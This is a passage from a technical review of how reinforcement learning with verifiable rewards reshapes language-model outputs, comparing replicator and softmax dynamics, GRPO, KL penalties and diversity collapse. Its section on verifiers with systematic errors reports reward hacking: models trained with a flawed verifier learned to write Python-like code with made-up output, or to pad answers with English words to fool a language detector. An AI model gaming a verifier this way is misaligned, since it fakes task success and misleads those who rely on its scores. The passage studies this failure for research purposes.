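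These power laws also conflict with the replicator equation, under which errors disappear exponentially. Rad and colleagues write on their project page that the probability of bad answers shrinks "exponentially" when J is positive, which contradicts the rates in their paper.

Rad and colleagues call their equation "replicator-style", which is defensible if "fitness" can mean any quantity that depends on the policy. If the fitness of mode i is p_i A_i/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO's equation becomes p_i times the difference between mode i's fitness and the average fitness. But almost any smooth flow that conserves probability and never revives an extinct type can be written this way, so we can predict very little from the label alone. If fitness is the reward itself, GRPO's flow still has the second factor of J(p) that separates the softmax flow from the replicator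 equation. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this difference in an appendix footnote, where they note that a flow with a single J(p) would leave the mix of correct modes unchanged.

### Verifiers with systematic errors

The rule about the sign of J depends on equal error rates within each class. Real verifiers often make predictable mistakes, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain phrase, and a model can learn to exploit them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors on sums of several decimal numbers. They trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO and measured accuracy on 500 new problems. At the training temperature, the models began at 20.6% and 16.2%:

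| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
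| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors mostly delayed training, as Rad and colleagues predict. The last verifier shows that their rule does not always extend to systematic errors. It accepts every correct answer, so its TPR is always 1 and J can never be negative, yet accuracy collapsed. The models had learned to write Python-like code and make up its output.

J can stay positive without accuracy reaching 100%. Suppose that 20% of responses are correct, 5% are wrong but contain a trigger phrase, and 75% are wrong without it. The verifier accepts the first two types, so J starts at 0.94. Under the replicator equation, these two types keep their ratio of four to one, so accuracy rises only to 80%. The FPR climbs towards 1 because the only wrong answers left are those the verifier accepts.

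The example explains a plateau, like the one with "Certainly", but not a collapse, because correct answers never lose probability in it. The collapse makes sense if the competing types are whole styles of answering. Python-style answers always earn 1, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning earns an average reward equal to its accuracy, which was about 0.2 at the start. The Python style therefore takes over, and overall accuracy falls because that style is rarely correct.

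Egashira and colleagues tried to predict which errors are dangerous. For each trigger, they calculated a "conditional advantage", the average advantage of the responses containing it when a perfect verifier scores them. They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers. Common triggers led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear and do little harm. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had nearly equal conditional advantages, −0.13 and −0.14. But "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of initial responses and final accuracy was 2%, while "let me verify" appeared in 5.9% and final accuracy was 89%.

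Under the replicator equation, any type with a payoff of 1 grows until the average payoff is also 1, which is hard to reconcile with the disappearance of a rewarded phrase. The softmax flow can shrink a rare type even when its reward is above average, because it has a second factor of p_i. However, the phrases also belong to different kinds of reasoning, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity.

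A verifier's initial J can also wrongly suggest that a model won't improve. Egashira and colleagues trained both models with a verifier that rejected every answer in English, so J started close to zero. Qwen first learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to fool the language detector with repeated English words. Both models improved at the arithmetic after a delay.

Occasional use of a perfect verifier can limit the damage. Using one every tenth step reduced most plateaus to delays. The "python" run still collapsed at that frequency, and preventing the collapse required a perfect verifier every second step.

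## Does training preserve several equally good answers?

Prompts with several correct answers provide the sharpest available test of the replicator equation, because accuracy rises under every equation derived so far, but the predicted mix of correct answers differs. The mix also matters in practice. Researchers report that RLVR often raises Pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, but lowers Pass@k, the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Many attribute the drop to diversity collapse, in which a model keeps producing a few correct solutions and loses the rest.

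### What each equation predicts

In the three-response example, A and B both earn a reward of 1 and start at 0.60 and 0.10. The replicator equation keeps A six times as likely as B. Under the softmax flow, which ordinary policy gradient follows, the logit of each correct answer rises at the rate p_i a, where a is the advantage that the correct answers share. The ratio therefore changes as follows:

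d(log(p_A/p_B))/dt = a (p_A − p_B)

With right-or-wrong rewards, a equals the error rate, so A's lead grows more slowly as the model improves. Dividing one logit's velocity by the other's shows whether the growth ever stops. The result is dz_A/dz_B = p_A/p_B = exp(z_A − z_B), which integrates to

exp(−z_B) − exp(−z_A) = constant

A's logit rises without limit, so exp(−z_A) tends to zero and B's logit levels off. A's lead over B therefore keeps growing, but slowly. It is 33 to 1 at 99% accuracy and about 100 to 1 at 99.9%. The same figures apply to GRPO.

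Sampling noise can eliminate one of two equally good answers. Cross learning, for example, follows the replicator equation only on average. Once C has gone, the expected value of A's share stays constant, but the share itself keeps moving until it reaches 0 or 1. Its average over many runs stays at the starting value of 0.60/0.70 = 0.857, so A is the only answer left in about 86% of runs and B in the other 14%.

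### Telling the mechanisms apart

Counting how often the initial favourite wins can separate the softmax flow from noise. The table gives A's share of the total probability of correct answers:

| Mechanism | Winner in repeated runs | A's final share, averaged over runs |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation, no noise | neither | 0.857 |
| Replicator equation with noise | A in 86% of runs | 0.857 |
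| Softmax flow with little noise | A in every run | close to 1 |
| Shared weights that strongly favour B | B in every run | close to 0 |

The example would make a poor experiment because A starts so far ahead that it would have to win 20 runs in a row before the chance of noise alone producing that result fell below 5%. If A started with a share of 0.55, six wins in a row would be enough. But noise can easily overturn such a small lead early on, so the experiment would need large groups or a low learning rate.

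The runs must also be long enough for noise to shift the shares substantially. Otherwise, the initial favourite will still be ahead in most runs, even though nothing has amplified its lead. Comparing average final shares avoids this problem, because noise alone doesn't change the average, however long the runs last.

When answers share weights, an experimenter also needs to test whether the winner depends on the starting shares. If the same answer still wins after the experimenter changes those shares, its head start can't be the reason.

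### A softmax policy with 20 options

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, ran an experiment close to this design. They trained a softmax table with 20 options, three of them correct, using GRPO for 300 steps. They tried three starting mixes with five random seeds each:

| Starting shares of the correct options | Result | Chance under noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | the favourite won 5 of 5 | 6% |
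| 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 | the favourite won 5 of 5 | 1% |
| equal | wins split 3, 1 and 1 | not applicable |

Noise alone would produce both sets of five wins less than once in a thousand attempts. The collapse was also nearly complete. The reported entropies correspond to a final share for the favourite of about 0.96 from the first start and 0.9 from the second, whereas noise alone would have left its average share at 0.57 and 0.41. These results favour the softmax flow over the replicator equation with noise, and shared weights can't explain them because the policy is a table.

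In the runs that started with the three options equal, noise must have broken the tie, because the exact softmax flow would have kept them equal. The split of 3, 1 and 1 doesn't show whether the softmax flow then amplified the leader or noise alone produced the result.

Lochab and colleagues attribute the collapse to a reward that doesn't distinguish between correct answers and an algorithm that samples from its own policy, so likelier answers receive more updates. Both conditions also hold in Cross learning, which nevertheless preserves the ratios between the probabilities of correct answers on average. The ratios drift only because of the second factor of p_i in the softmax flow.

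They also compare GRPO to a Pólya urn, in which one draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The comparison fits the replicator equation better than it fits GRPO, because each colour's expected share in the standard urn stays constant and, with probability one, no colour's share shrinks to zero.

### Language models trained on mathematics

Lochab and colleagues then trained three language models on 10,000 competition-style maths problems, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. They compared GRPO with their own method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), which gives extra weight to correct responses that the model considers unlikely. The table shows averages over five benchmarks:

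| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

UCPO improved Pass@64 for every model but lowered Pass@1 by two points for the smallest. The largest single-benchmark gain highlighted in the paper was ten points on AIME 2024, or three of its 30 problems.

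Pass@64 says little about the ratio between correct answers, however. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k depends on the total probability of the correct answers, not on how that probability is divided among them. A model that always gives the same correct proof has a perfect Pass@64. When average Pass@1 rises and average Pass@64 falls, the model must have improved on some problems and become worse at others. Neither the softmax flow nor the replicator equation for a single prompt describes this change across prompts.

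A more relevant measure is the fraction of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that don't appear in the other correct solutions to the same problem. Lochab and colleagues found that it averaged 0.182 after GRPO and 0.215 after UCPO. This shows that the training rule affects diversity among correct answers, but not which mechanism reduces it under GRPO. Identifying the mechanism would require knowing each solution method's share before training and which method won in each of several runs. The benchmark problems also weren't in the training set, so training could affect the answers to them only through the shared weights.

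### Problems with a complete list of answers

Sinha and colleagues used tasks where they could measure coverage directly. Their method, inverse probability scaling (IPS), divides the reward for each outcome by that outcome's probability. They estimate this probability from how often the outcome occurs in the group.

One task was a walk across a grid from one corner, with several regions of equally high reward. In the two-dimensional version, GRPO put most of its probability on one of the four regions, while IPS covered all four. The distance between the learned and target distributions was 0.028 for GRPO and 0.003 for IPS. In four dimensions the gap was much smaller, with distances of 0.00052 and 0.00037. The regions are at different distances from the starting corner, so they probably didn't start equally likely. The result is consistent with either the softmax flow or noise, and telling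 them apart would require the regions' starting probabilities and a count of how often each region won.

A second grid had two outcomes with the same reward. Thirty-five paths led to outcome A and seven to outcome B. The policy trained with GRPO ended up reaching A nearly every time, although it had found both outcomes early in training, while IPS kept both at similar frequencies. If all 42 paths had started equally likely, noise alone would have led to A in 83% of runs, so this result is weak evidence against noise. It is more informative about the effect of shared parameters. In a table with a separate logit for each path, equally likely paths would stay equally likely under the softmax flow, and A would remain five times as likely as B. Paths on a grid share steps, however, so an update to one path changes the probabilities of many others.

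The language-model experiments used HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known, finite set of valid answers. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on at most 50 problems per task, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer, and measured the percentage of valid answers that the trained model produced:

| Task | GRPO | IPS |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit a set of observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
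| 3D block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean formulas that fit a set of examples | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These differences are large and are averaged over five seeds. GRPO's coverage varied by less than half a percentage point between seeds, as it might if the same answers survived every time. But different answers can produce the same coverage, and the results don't list the surviving answers or their starting probabilities, so they can't distinguish the softmax flow from noise or from shared weights. The five seeds would be enough for a first attempt at the test if someone compared the surviving answers with those the untrained model gave the highest probability.

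The molecule experiment is less directly relevant to the question. A small chemical language model generated candidate drugs, and its reward combined predicted binding strength, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. Over three seeds, IPS found an average of 7,371 distinct molecules with a reward above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for the established method REINVENT. On a harder task that allowed only certain chemical reactions, IPS found 1,478 and REINVENT found one. The molecules' rewards differ, and the comparison doesn't include ordinary GRPO, so the experiment tests whether IPS is useful, not whether any ratio stays constant.

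### When accuracy collapses too

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* reports a more severe failure, in which accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly in some runs. The experiments used Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO and several variants, including some that penalize distance from the starting model.

The paper defines a strategy as a group of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. To measure how two responses interact, it calculates the inner product of the gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the network's weights. A positive value means that reinforcing one response also makes the other more likely. Responses belong to the same strategy if they reinforce each other and interact in similar ways with all the other responses. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, pairs of responses that used the same solution method had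 much stronger positive interactions than pairs that used different methods.

If ν is the total probability of a strategy on one prompt, the paper's equation is

change in ν per step = η ν f + noise

The average of f over all strategies is zero, so the equation has the replicator form. But f measures the total effect on a strategy of updates from every training prompt, transmitted through the shared weights, rather than the strategy's own reward. Updates on thousands of other problems may reinforce brute-force calculation, while doing little for an equally reliable specialised trick. Two equally correct strategies can therefore have different values of f, and the proof of collapse relies on this difference. In this account, the strategy with the largest f wins even if it started behind.

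The theorem requires one strategy to take over in far fewer steps than a response has tokens. Its supporting lemmas conflict on whether this is possible. In one, the relative change in a response's probability is about η per step, and in another it is about η times the response length. At the slower rate, no strategy could take over in so few steps.

Under a second theorem, a model needs a minimum number of strategies to stay accurate on varied problems. The paper concludes that training eliminates strategies until too few remain to keep the model accurate. As evidence, it reports that a warning signal, the alignment between the gradients of different responses, rose before accuracy fell. This signal doesn't identify which strategy won or whether it was the most likely one at the start.

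Under both the softmax flow and the replicator equation, expected accuracy on a single prompt never decreases if the verifier is reliable and the steps are small. Something else must therefore have caused the drop in accuracy, such as interference through shared weights or steps that were too large. The same cause could also explain the loss of strategies.

The paper's remedy, Mesh Learning, gives the model four suggested strategies for each training problem and penalises unequal growth among them. Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on the AIME 2026 competition problems with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with GRPO. GRPO with the suggestions but without the penalty also scored 43.3%, so the penalty appears essential to the gain.

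### How the corrections change the equation

The proposed remedies have different targets. The table shows what each does to two correct answers in a policy with one logit per answer:

| Rule | Rate of change of log(p_A/p_B) | Where the ratio settles |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 0 | at its starting value |
| Softmax flow | a (p_A − p_B) | nowhere, since A's lead keeps growing |
| IPS | −R (p_A − p_B) | 1 to 1 |
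| UCPO's objective | (e − τ)(q_A − q_B) | 1 to 1 |
| Mesh Learning's penalty alone | −μ (s_A − s_B) | at its starting value |

In the IPS row, R is the sum of all possible outcomes' rewards. Sinha and colleagues derive the logit velocity r_i − p_i R and prove that each outcome's probability converges to r_i/R. At the start of the three-response example, B's probability would rise at 0.102 per unit of time and A's at only 0.012. Equally good answers move towards equal probability because IPS combines division by the probability with the ordinary softmax gradient, which raises the sampled outcome's logit but also lowers every logit in proportion to its probability. Exponential weights makes the same division but raises only the sampled option's score, and it follows the replicator equation.

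IPS improves coverage but no longer maximises reward. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers with a reward of 1 and a hundred wrong ones with partial credit of 0.1. The correct answers contribute 2 of the total reward of 12, so they end up with only 17% of the probability. Small groups also limit the correction, because an answer that doesn't appear in the group gets no boost.

UCPO adds a penalty with weight τ on uneven shares among the correct answers. In its row, e is the error rate and q_A is A's share of the correct probability. The most likely correct answer gains share while the error rate is above τ, and the others catch up once the error rate falls below τ. With τ = 0.2, the value used for the 1.5B model, this switch happens at 80% accuracy.

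Lochab and colleagues' version for sampled responses behaves differently on average. It keeps GRPO's total advantage for the correct responses but shifts it towards the unlikely ones. The advantages in a group still sum to zero, so each logit moves by its answer's total advantage. With τ below 1, the favourite still receives the most, and its lead grows at 1 − τ times GRPO's rate instead of reversing. In the 20-option test, UCPO kept the correct options close to uniform, which is closer to what the objective predicts.

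Mesh Learning's penalty compares each strategy's growth since the start of training. In its row, μ is the penalty's weight, and s_A is the softmax of the changes in log-probability. The penalty is zero when all the strategies have grown by the same factor, which is what the replicator equation predicts for equal rewards. Ahmadi and colleagues get the same ratio with a different method, TraFL, which trains a diffusion language model towards its starting distribution multiplied by exp(βr), where β sets the strength of the reward. This target is the replicator solution at time β.

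An entropy bonus, the usual way to encourage variety, also makes equally good answers equally likely in the end. With a bonus of weight τ, the best policy has probabilities proportional to exp(r_i/τ), where r_i is the reward for answer i. Wrong answers therefore always keep some probability, although Lochab and colleagues state that they have none when τ is small. In their own 20-option test, the probability of wrong options grew as they raised the bonus, as the formula predicts.

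### Is collapse unavoidable?

Sinha and colleagues argue that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable. This is nearly right for the softmax flow. They describe A's lead over B as growing exponentially, but it eventually grows only as the square root of training time.

The claim is false as a statement about the objective, because the replicator equation reaches the same maximum while keeping the ratio between equally good answers constant. Sinha and colleagues suggest that an entropy bonus only delays collapse, but it also changes which policy is optimal.

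Ahmadi and colleagues make the opposite mistake. They describe concentration as a result of sampled updates and decline to claim that exact average updates must cause it, but exact average updates do cause it in a softmax table with unequal starting probabilities.

Their experiments also suggest that collapse can be mild in practice. They took 16 responses per problem from LLaDA-8B-Instruct and from a version trained with ESPO, a reward-maximising method, then used a language model to judge which model's correct solutions contained more distinct approaches. On MATH-500, the judge chose the original model on 10.0% of problems and the ESPO version on 7.5%, and rated the rest as ties. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the figures were 34.0% and 31.1%. Sixteen responses are too few to reveal the loss of rare solutions, but a severe collapse among the common ones should have produced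 a larger gap in the original model's favour.

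## What does a KL penalty do to the prediction?

Many fine-tuning algorithms subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which grows as the model moves away from a frozen reference policy. The replicator equation predicts the outcome of ordinary softmax policy gradient better with this penalty than without it. The equation and the algorithm end at the same policy, with the same ratio between equally good answers, if every response has its own logit, training runs until it converges, and the code computes the gradient of the penalty correctly.

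The KL penalty measures distance from a fixed reference policy. It is easy to confuse with the proximal KL step, which measures distance from the previous policy and so lets the policy keep moving indefinitely. Rad and colleagues derive the replicator equation from the proximal step but label the result "GRPO with KL regularization". GRPO's own KL term uses the fixed reference, which leads to a different equation.

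### The penalised replicator equation

Write ref_i for the reference policy's probability of response i. The penalised objective is

Σ_i p_i r_i − β Σ_i p_i log(p_i/ref_i)

Its derivative with respect to p_i is r_i − β log(p_i/ref_i) − β. The final β is the same for every response, so it cancels when the equation subtracts the average. The payoff therefore becomes

u_i = r_i − β log(p_i/ref_i)

and the penalised replicator equation is dp_i/dt = p_i (u_i − ū), where ū is the average of the u_i. A response that has become more common than in the reference pays a charge, and one that has become rarer receives a bonus.

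Subtracting the per-head growth rates of two responses gives

d(log(p_i/p_j))/dt = r_i − r_j − β [log(p_i/p_j) − log(ref_i/ref_j)]

Instead of changing at a constant rate, the log-ratio now approaches a fixed value, and its distance from that value shrinks exponentially at rate β. Setting the right side to zero gives the end point, known as the Gibbs distribution:

p_i* = ref_i exp(r_i/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_j ref_j exp(r_j/β)

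Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same distribution directly from the objective with a Lagrange multiplier. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) rewrites the objective as β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*). The divergence is zero only at p*, so p* is the unique optimum. It depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

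With a KL penalty, the final policy the equation predicts does not depend on where training started. If A and B are equally good, their final ratio is the one in the reference policy, even if training began from a different policy.

### Early stopping has the same effect

Training usually starts at the reference policy. In that case the solution is

p_i(t) ∝ ref_i exp(s r_i), with s = (1 − e^(−βt))/β

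The unpenalised solution has the same form, with t in place of s. The penalised run therefore follows the same path more slowly and converges to the policy that the unpenalised run reaches at time 1/β. Stopping an unpenalised run at time t gives the same policy as running a penalised one to convergence with β = 1/t.

In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the penalty multiplies the reference probabilities of A and B by exp(2) = 7.39 before rescaling:

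| β | A | B | C | Time when an unpenalised run reaches this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.123 | 0.136 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.810 | 0.135 | 0.055 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.00002 | 10 |

A remains six times as likely as B in every row.

The equivalence also implies that a strong penalty limits improvement on hard prompts. If the reference answers correctly with probability 0.1%, β = 0.5 raises this only to 0.7%, however long training continues. *SAGE* (2026) proves a general bound: the total shift in probability is at most (exp(R_max/β) − 1) times the reference's success rate, where R_max is the largest reward. When β is small, the bound imposes no limit. Reaching 50% from 0.1% requires β to be about 1/6.9, because an unpenalised replicator run takes 6.9 units of time to get there.

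Successive penalised runs add up in the same way. If two runs each converge with β = 1, and the second uses the first's result as its reference, the final policy is the one that a single run with β = 0.5 would reach. *GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to divide one overall objective between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The identity assumes that both stages have the same reward. In the paper's derivation, that reward is 1 for matching the next token of a demonstration, but the later reinforcement learning stage scores whole answers.

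Resetting the reference at regular intervals therefore weakens the penalty, and resetting it after every update turns the penalty into a proximal KL step.

### Softmax gradient has the same end point

Now apply ordinary gradient ascent on the logits to the penalised objective. Let g_i be the gap between response i's current logit and its logit at the Gibbs distribution. The two rules become

replicator: dg_i/dt = −β g_i

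softmax gradient: dg/dt = −β J(p) g

up to a constant shared by all the logits, which has no effect on the probabilities. Here J(p) is the matrix diag(p) − p pᵀ from the earlier derivations. As long as every probability is positive, J(p) g is zero only when all the gaps are equal, and equal gaps mean that the policy is already the Gibbs distribution. The extra factor of J(p) therefore changes the path and the timing but not the outcome.

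One more step is needed, because the softmax flow could in principle stall near a corner where some probabilities approach zero. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, rule this out for an entropy bonus of weight τ. They prove that the smallest probability stays above a positive constant throughout training, and that each update multiplies the remaining error by at most

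1 − τη × (smallest current probability)

The error therefore shrinks exponentially. Replacing each reward r_i with r_i + β log ref_i, and τ with β, turns their entropy bonus into a KL penalty. The argument still works, but the constants change because the original ones are for rewards between 0 and 1. They also prove that, without regularisation, the shortfall in reward cannot shrink at a faster rate than 1/t.

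The path still differs from the replicator's. The table solves both equations numerically for the three responses with β = 0.5:

| Time | A-to-B ratio, replicator | A-to-B ratio, softmax gradient | Accuracy, replicator | Accuracy, softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 89% | 80% |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 94% | 89% |
| 30 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 95% | 93% |
| Limit | 6.0 | 6.0 | 95% | 95% |

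At first, A pulls ahead as it would without a penalty. The ratio peaks at about 8.6, and then the penalty slowly restores it. Near the end, the slowest part of the error shrinks at rate 0.036 under the softmax gradient and 0.5 under the replicator. Someone who stopped the run at t = 10 would see diversity falling and might conclude the penalty had failed to preserve it.

*Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends exponential convergence to policies whose logits are linear combinations of fixed features. It assumes that the same features can represent the regularised values of the actions, up to a baseline for each state. A language model learns its features during training, so neither result covers it.

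### Weak penalties, short runs and normalised rewards

Even under the replicator equation, convergence to the penalised optimum takes time proportional to 1/β, so it is slow when β is small. With β = 0.001, a penalised replicator run at t = 10 has reached the same point as an unpenalised run at t = 9.95, so the penalty has had almost no effect by then.

The delay is longer under the softmax gradient. Once C is rare, the log-ratio of A to B returns to its reference value at a rate of 2β p_A p_B, or about 0.24β near the end point. With β = 0.001, its distance from that value takes about 4,000 units of time to shrink by a factor of 2.7. The unpenalised softmax flow reaches 99% accuracy in only 55 units, and by then A is 33 times as likely as B. A penalised run that stops at high accuracy would therefore show nearly all of this drift, although the optimum of its objective has a ratio of six to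 one. Runs with no penalty, such as the Python experiments of Rad and colleagues, have no such optimum to return to.

GRPO creates a separate problem because it divides the reward by its standard deviation but leaves the KL term unchanged. When the reward and the KL penalty balance, the success rate p is a fixed point of Mroueh's idealised GRPO, and its log-odds equal the reference log-odds plus 1/(β √(p(1 − p))). This added term grows faster than the log-odds of p as p approaches 1. In the three-response example with large groups, the reward and penalty can balance only if β is above about 2.2. With a weaker penalty, accuracy keeps rising until the small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation takes effect. The Gibbs formula with the stated β therefore underestimates GRPO's final accuracy.

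Later in *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues analyse GRPO with a fixed reference and get a third answer. Their reward term has the softmax flow's extra factor of p(1 − p), while their penalty term has the replicator's form. Their equilibrium therefore depends on the learning rate, which is impossible for gradient ascent on a single objective.

The qualitative conclusion that a penalty keeps accuracy from reaching 0 or 1 still holds for plain rewards. The log-odds of a correct answer move by J/β and then stop, where J is Youden's index for the verifier and β is the penalty's coefficient. For example, a verifier with J = −0.1 and a penalty with β = 0.1 would lower accuracy from 70% to 46%.

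### When the code optimises a different penalty

Training code cannot sum over every possible response to compute the KL divergence, so it estimates the divergence from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators. If ρ is the reference probability of a sampled token divided by its current probability, they are

K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

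Both estimators equal the KL divergence on average, but K3 varies less. But training needs the gradient of the divergence, and the gradient the code computes depends on where it puts the estimate. Code that subtracts the estimate from the reward treats it as a fixed number that changes the advantage. Code that adds the estimate to the loss differentiates it directly, which ignores how the update changes which tokens the model samples.

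| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Behaviour in training on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | that of the stated penalty | stable |
| K1 in the loss | zero | unstable in some runs |
| K3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | that of the reversed divergence, KL(ref ‖ p), for each token | stable |

K1 in the loss adds noise but effectively no penalty. K3 in the reward can be worse than no penalty. If a response has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, the true penalty adds 2.3β to its reward, which helps it recover, whereas K3 subtracts 6.7β and pushes its probability down further. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to high bias and variance, and this reversed sign is a plausible source of the bias.

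GRPO's choice leads to a stable end point, but not the Gibbs distribution. For responses one token long and without reward normalisation, the logits follow

dz_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄) + β (ref_i − p_i)

Setting this to zero gives

p_i = β ref_i / (β + r̄ − r_i)

Equally good answers again keep their reference ratio, so A ends six times as likely as B. But C ends with a probability of 0.108 at β = 0.5, about twice the Gibbs value. At β = 0.01, C's probability is about 0.003 under this formula and about 10⁻⁴⁴ under the Gibbs distribution. In longer responses, each token's penalty depends on a prefix that the trained model generated, so the formula does not apply exactly.

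Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's developers may have chosen the estimator because it accurately estimates the value of the KL divergence, and overlooked how it behaves as a loss.

Shah and colleagues trained two models on the MATH dataset for their main comparison. With β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B's scores were on average 6% higher on maths tests and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms, with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% and 4%. Lower values of β gave higher scores with both methods, as both end-point formulas predict. The scores measure accuracy after a fixed amount of training, so they do not show whether either run had reached its end point.

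### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

Researchers give opposite answers to this question. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the Gibbs distribution gives every response a positive probability if the reference does. This is true, but the guarantee is weak because a positive probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴⁴.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the objective itself causes collapse when β is small or correct answers earn equal rewards. Its project page of the same title (2026) describes two mechanisms. First, a small difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability, so with β = 0.001, scoring 0.01 more than another response multiplies a response's relative probability by about 22,000. Second, responses with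 equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference policy at every β, so lowering β does not make a rare answer more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one.

The first mechanism is a cause of collapse when rewards are graded. The second preserves an existing imbalance but cannot make it worse. If training raises the ratio between two equally rewarded answers, the cause must be something other than the objective's optimum, such as the path the softmax gradient takes, sampling noise or shared weights. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a better optimiser would not make such answers equally common.

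One remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, changes the rewards so that good answers are equally likely at the optimum. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, B would need an extra reward of β log 6, or 0.90. At β = 0.001, it would need only 0.0018.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that a KL penalty cannot prevent concentration on one strategy if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by enough relative to β. If two strategies start equally likely, a gap of 4.6β is enough to give the better one 99% of the probability. The theorem does not apply when the rewards are equal, but these are "effective" rewards, which describe how strategies compete during training and may differ between equally correct strategies. The paper's GRPO runs with a KL penalty also eventually lost accuracy, which is consistent with the theorem but does not show that they had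 reached the optimum it describes.

A model may also be unable to represent the Gibbs distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when β is small, even a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs any difference in closeness to the reference. Suppose a model can either always answer A, or keep A and B at a ratio of six to one but make errors 1% of the time. Always answering A scores higher on the penalised objective once β falls below about 0.05. The Gibbs distribution would score higher than either, but this model cannot represent it.

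The penalty for losing a correct answer is also very small. Going from a six-to-one mix of A and B to A alone raises the penalty by only β log(7/6), or 0.15β. At β = 0.001, an accuracy gain of less than 0.02 percentage points would offset that. The usual penalty does increase when a policy misses valid parts of the reference distribution, although *ARMOR* (2026) states that it does not. The increase is small enough to be consistent with its experiments, in which standard penalties let the model lose valid ways of reasoning and strong ones also suppressed useful exploration. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also faults the standard reverse KL divergence and proposes other divergences to preserve diversity.

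### Entropy bonuses and the selection-mutation equation

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, because the divergence from a uniform distribution over K responses is log K minus the entropy. Training with the bonus therefore ends at the Gibbs distribution with equal reference probabilities. In the three-response example with a bonus of weight τ = 0.5, A and B each end at 0.468 and C at 0.063.

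The early-stopping equivalence does not hold here, because a language model does not start from a uniform policy. A uniform reference also works poorly when wrong responses greatly outnumber right ones. With one correct response and a million wrong ones, τ has to be below about 0.07 for the correct one to get half of the probability.

The same mathematics appears in older work on learning in games. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, describe softmax both as the best policy under an entropy bonus and as the form of the replicator equation's solution. Karl Tuyls and colleagues had already connected the two ideas in 2003 through Q-learning, in which a learner keeps an estimate Q_i of each option's reward. Suppose that the learner chooses options with probabilities proportional to exp(Q_i/τ) and moves each estimate towards the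 true reward at rate α:

dQ_i/dt = α (r_i − Q_i)

Passing the estimates through the softmax function gives the selection-mutation equation:

dp_i/dt = (α/τ) p_i (r_i − r̄) − α p_i (log p_i − Σ_j p_j log p_j)

The first term is replicator selection. The second term acts like mutation, because it keeps returning probability to rare options. Their sum is α/τ times the replicator equation with an entropy bonus of weight τ.

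This derivation assumes that the learner updates every estimate equally often. If it updates only the estimate for the option it has just tried, each estimate changes at the rate α p_i (r_i − Q_i). The estimates still converge to the true rewards, so the final policy is the same, but the estimates for rarely chosen options take longer to converge.

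## Can the equation predict responses the model rarely or never gives?

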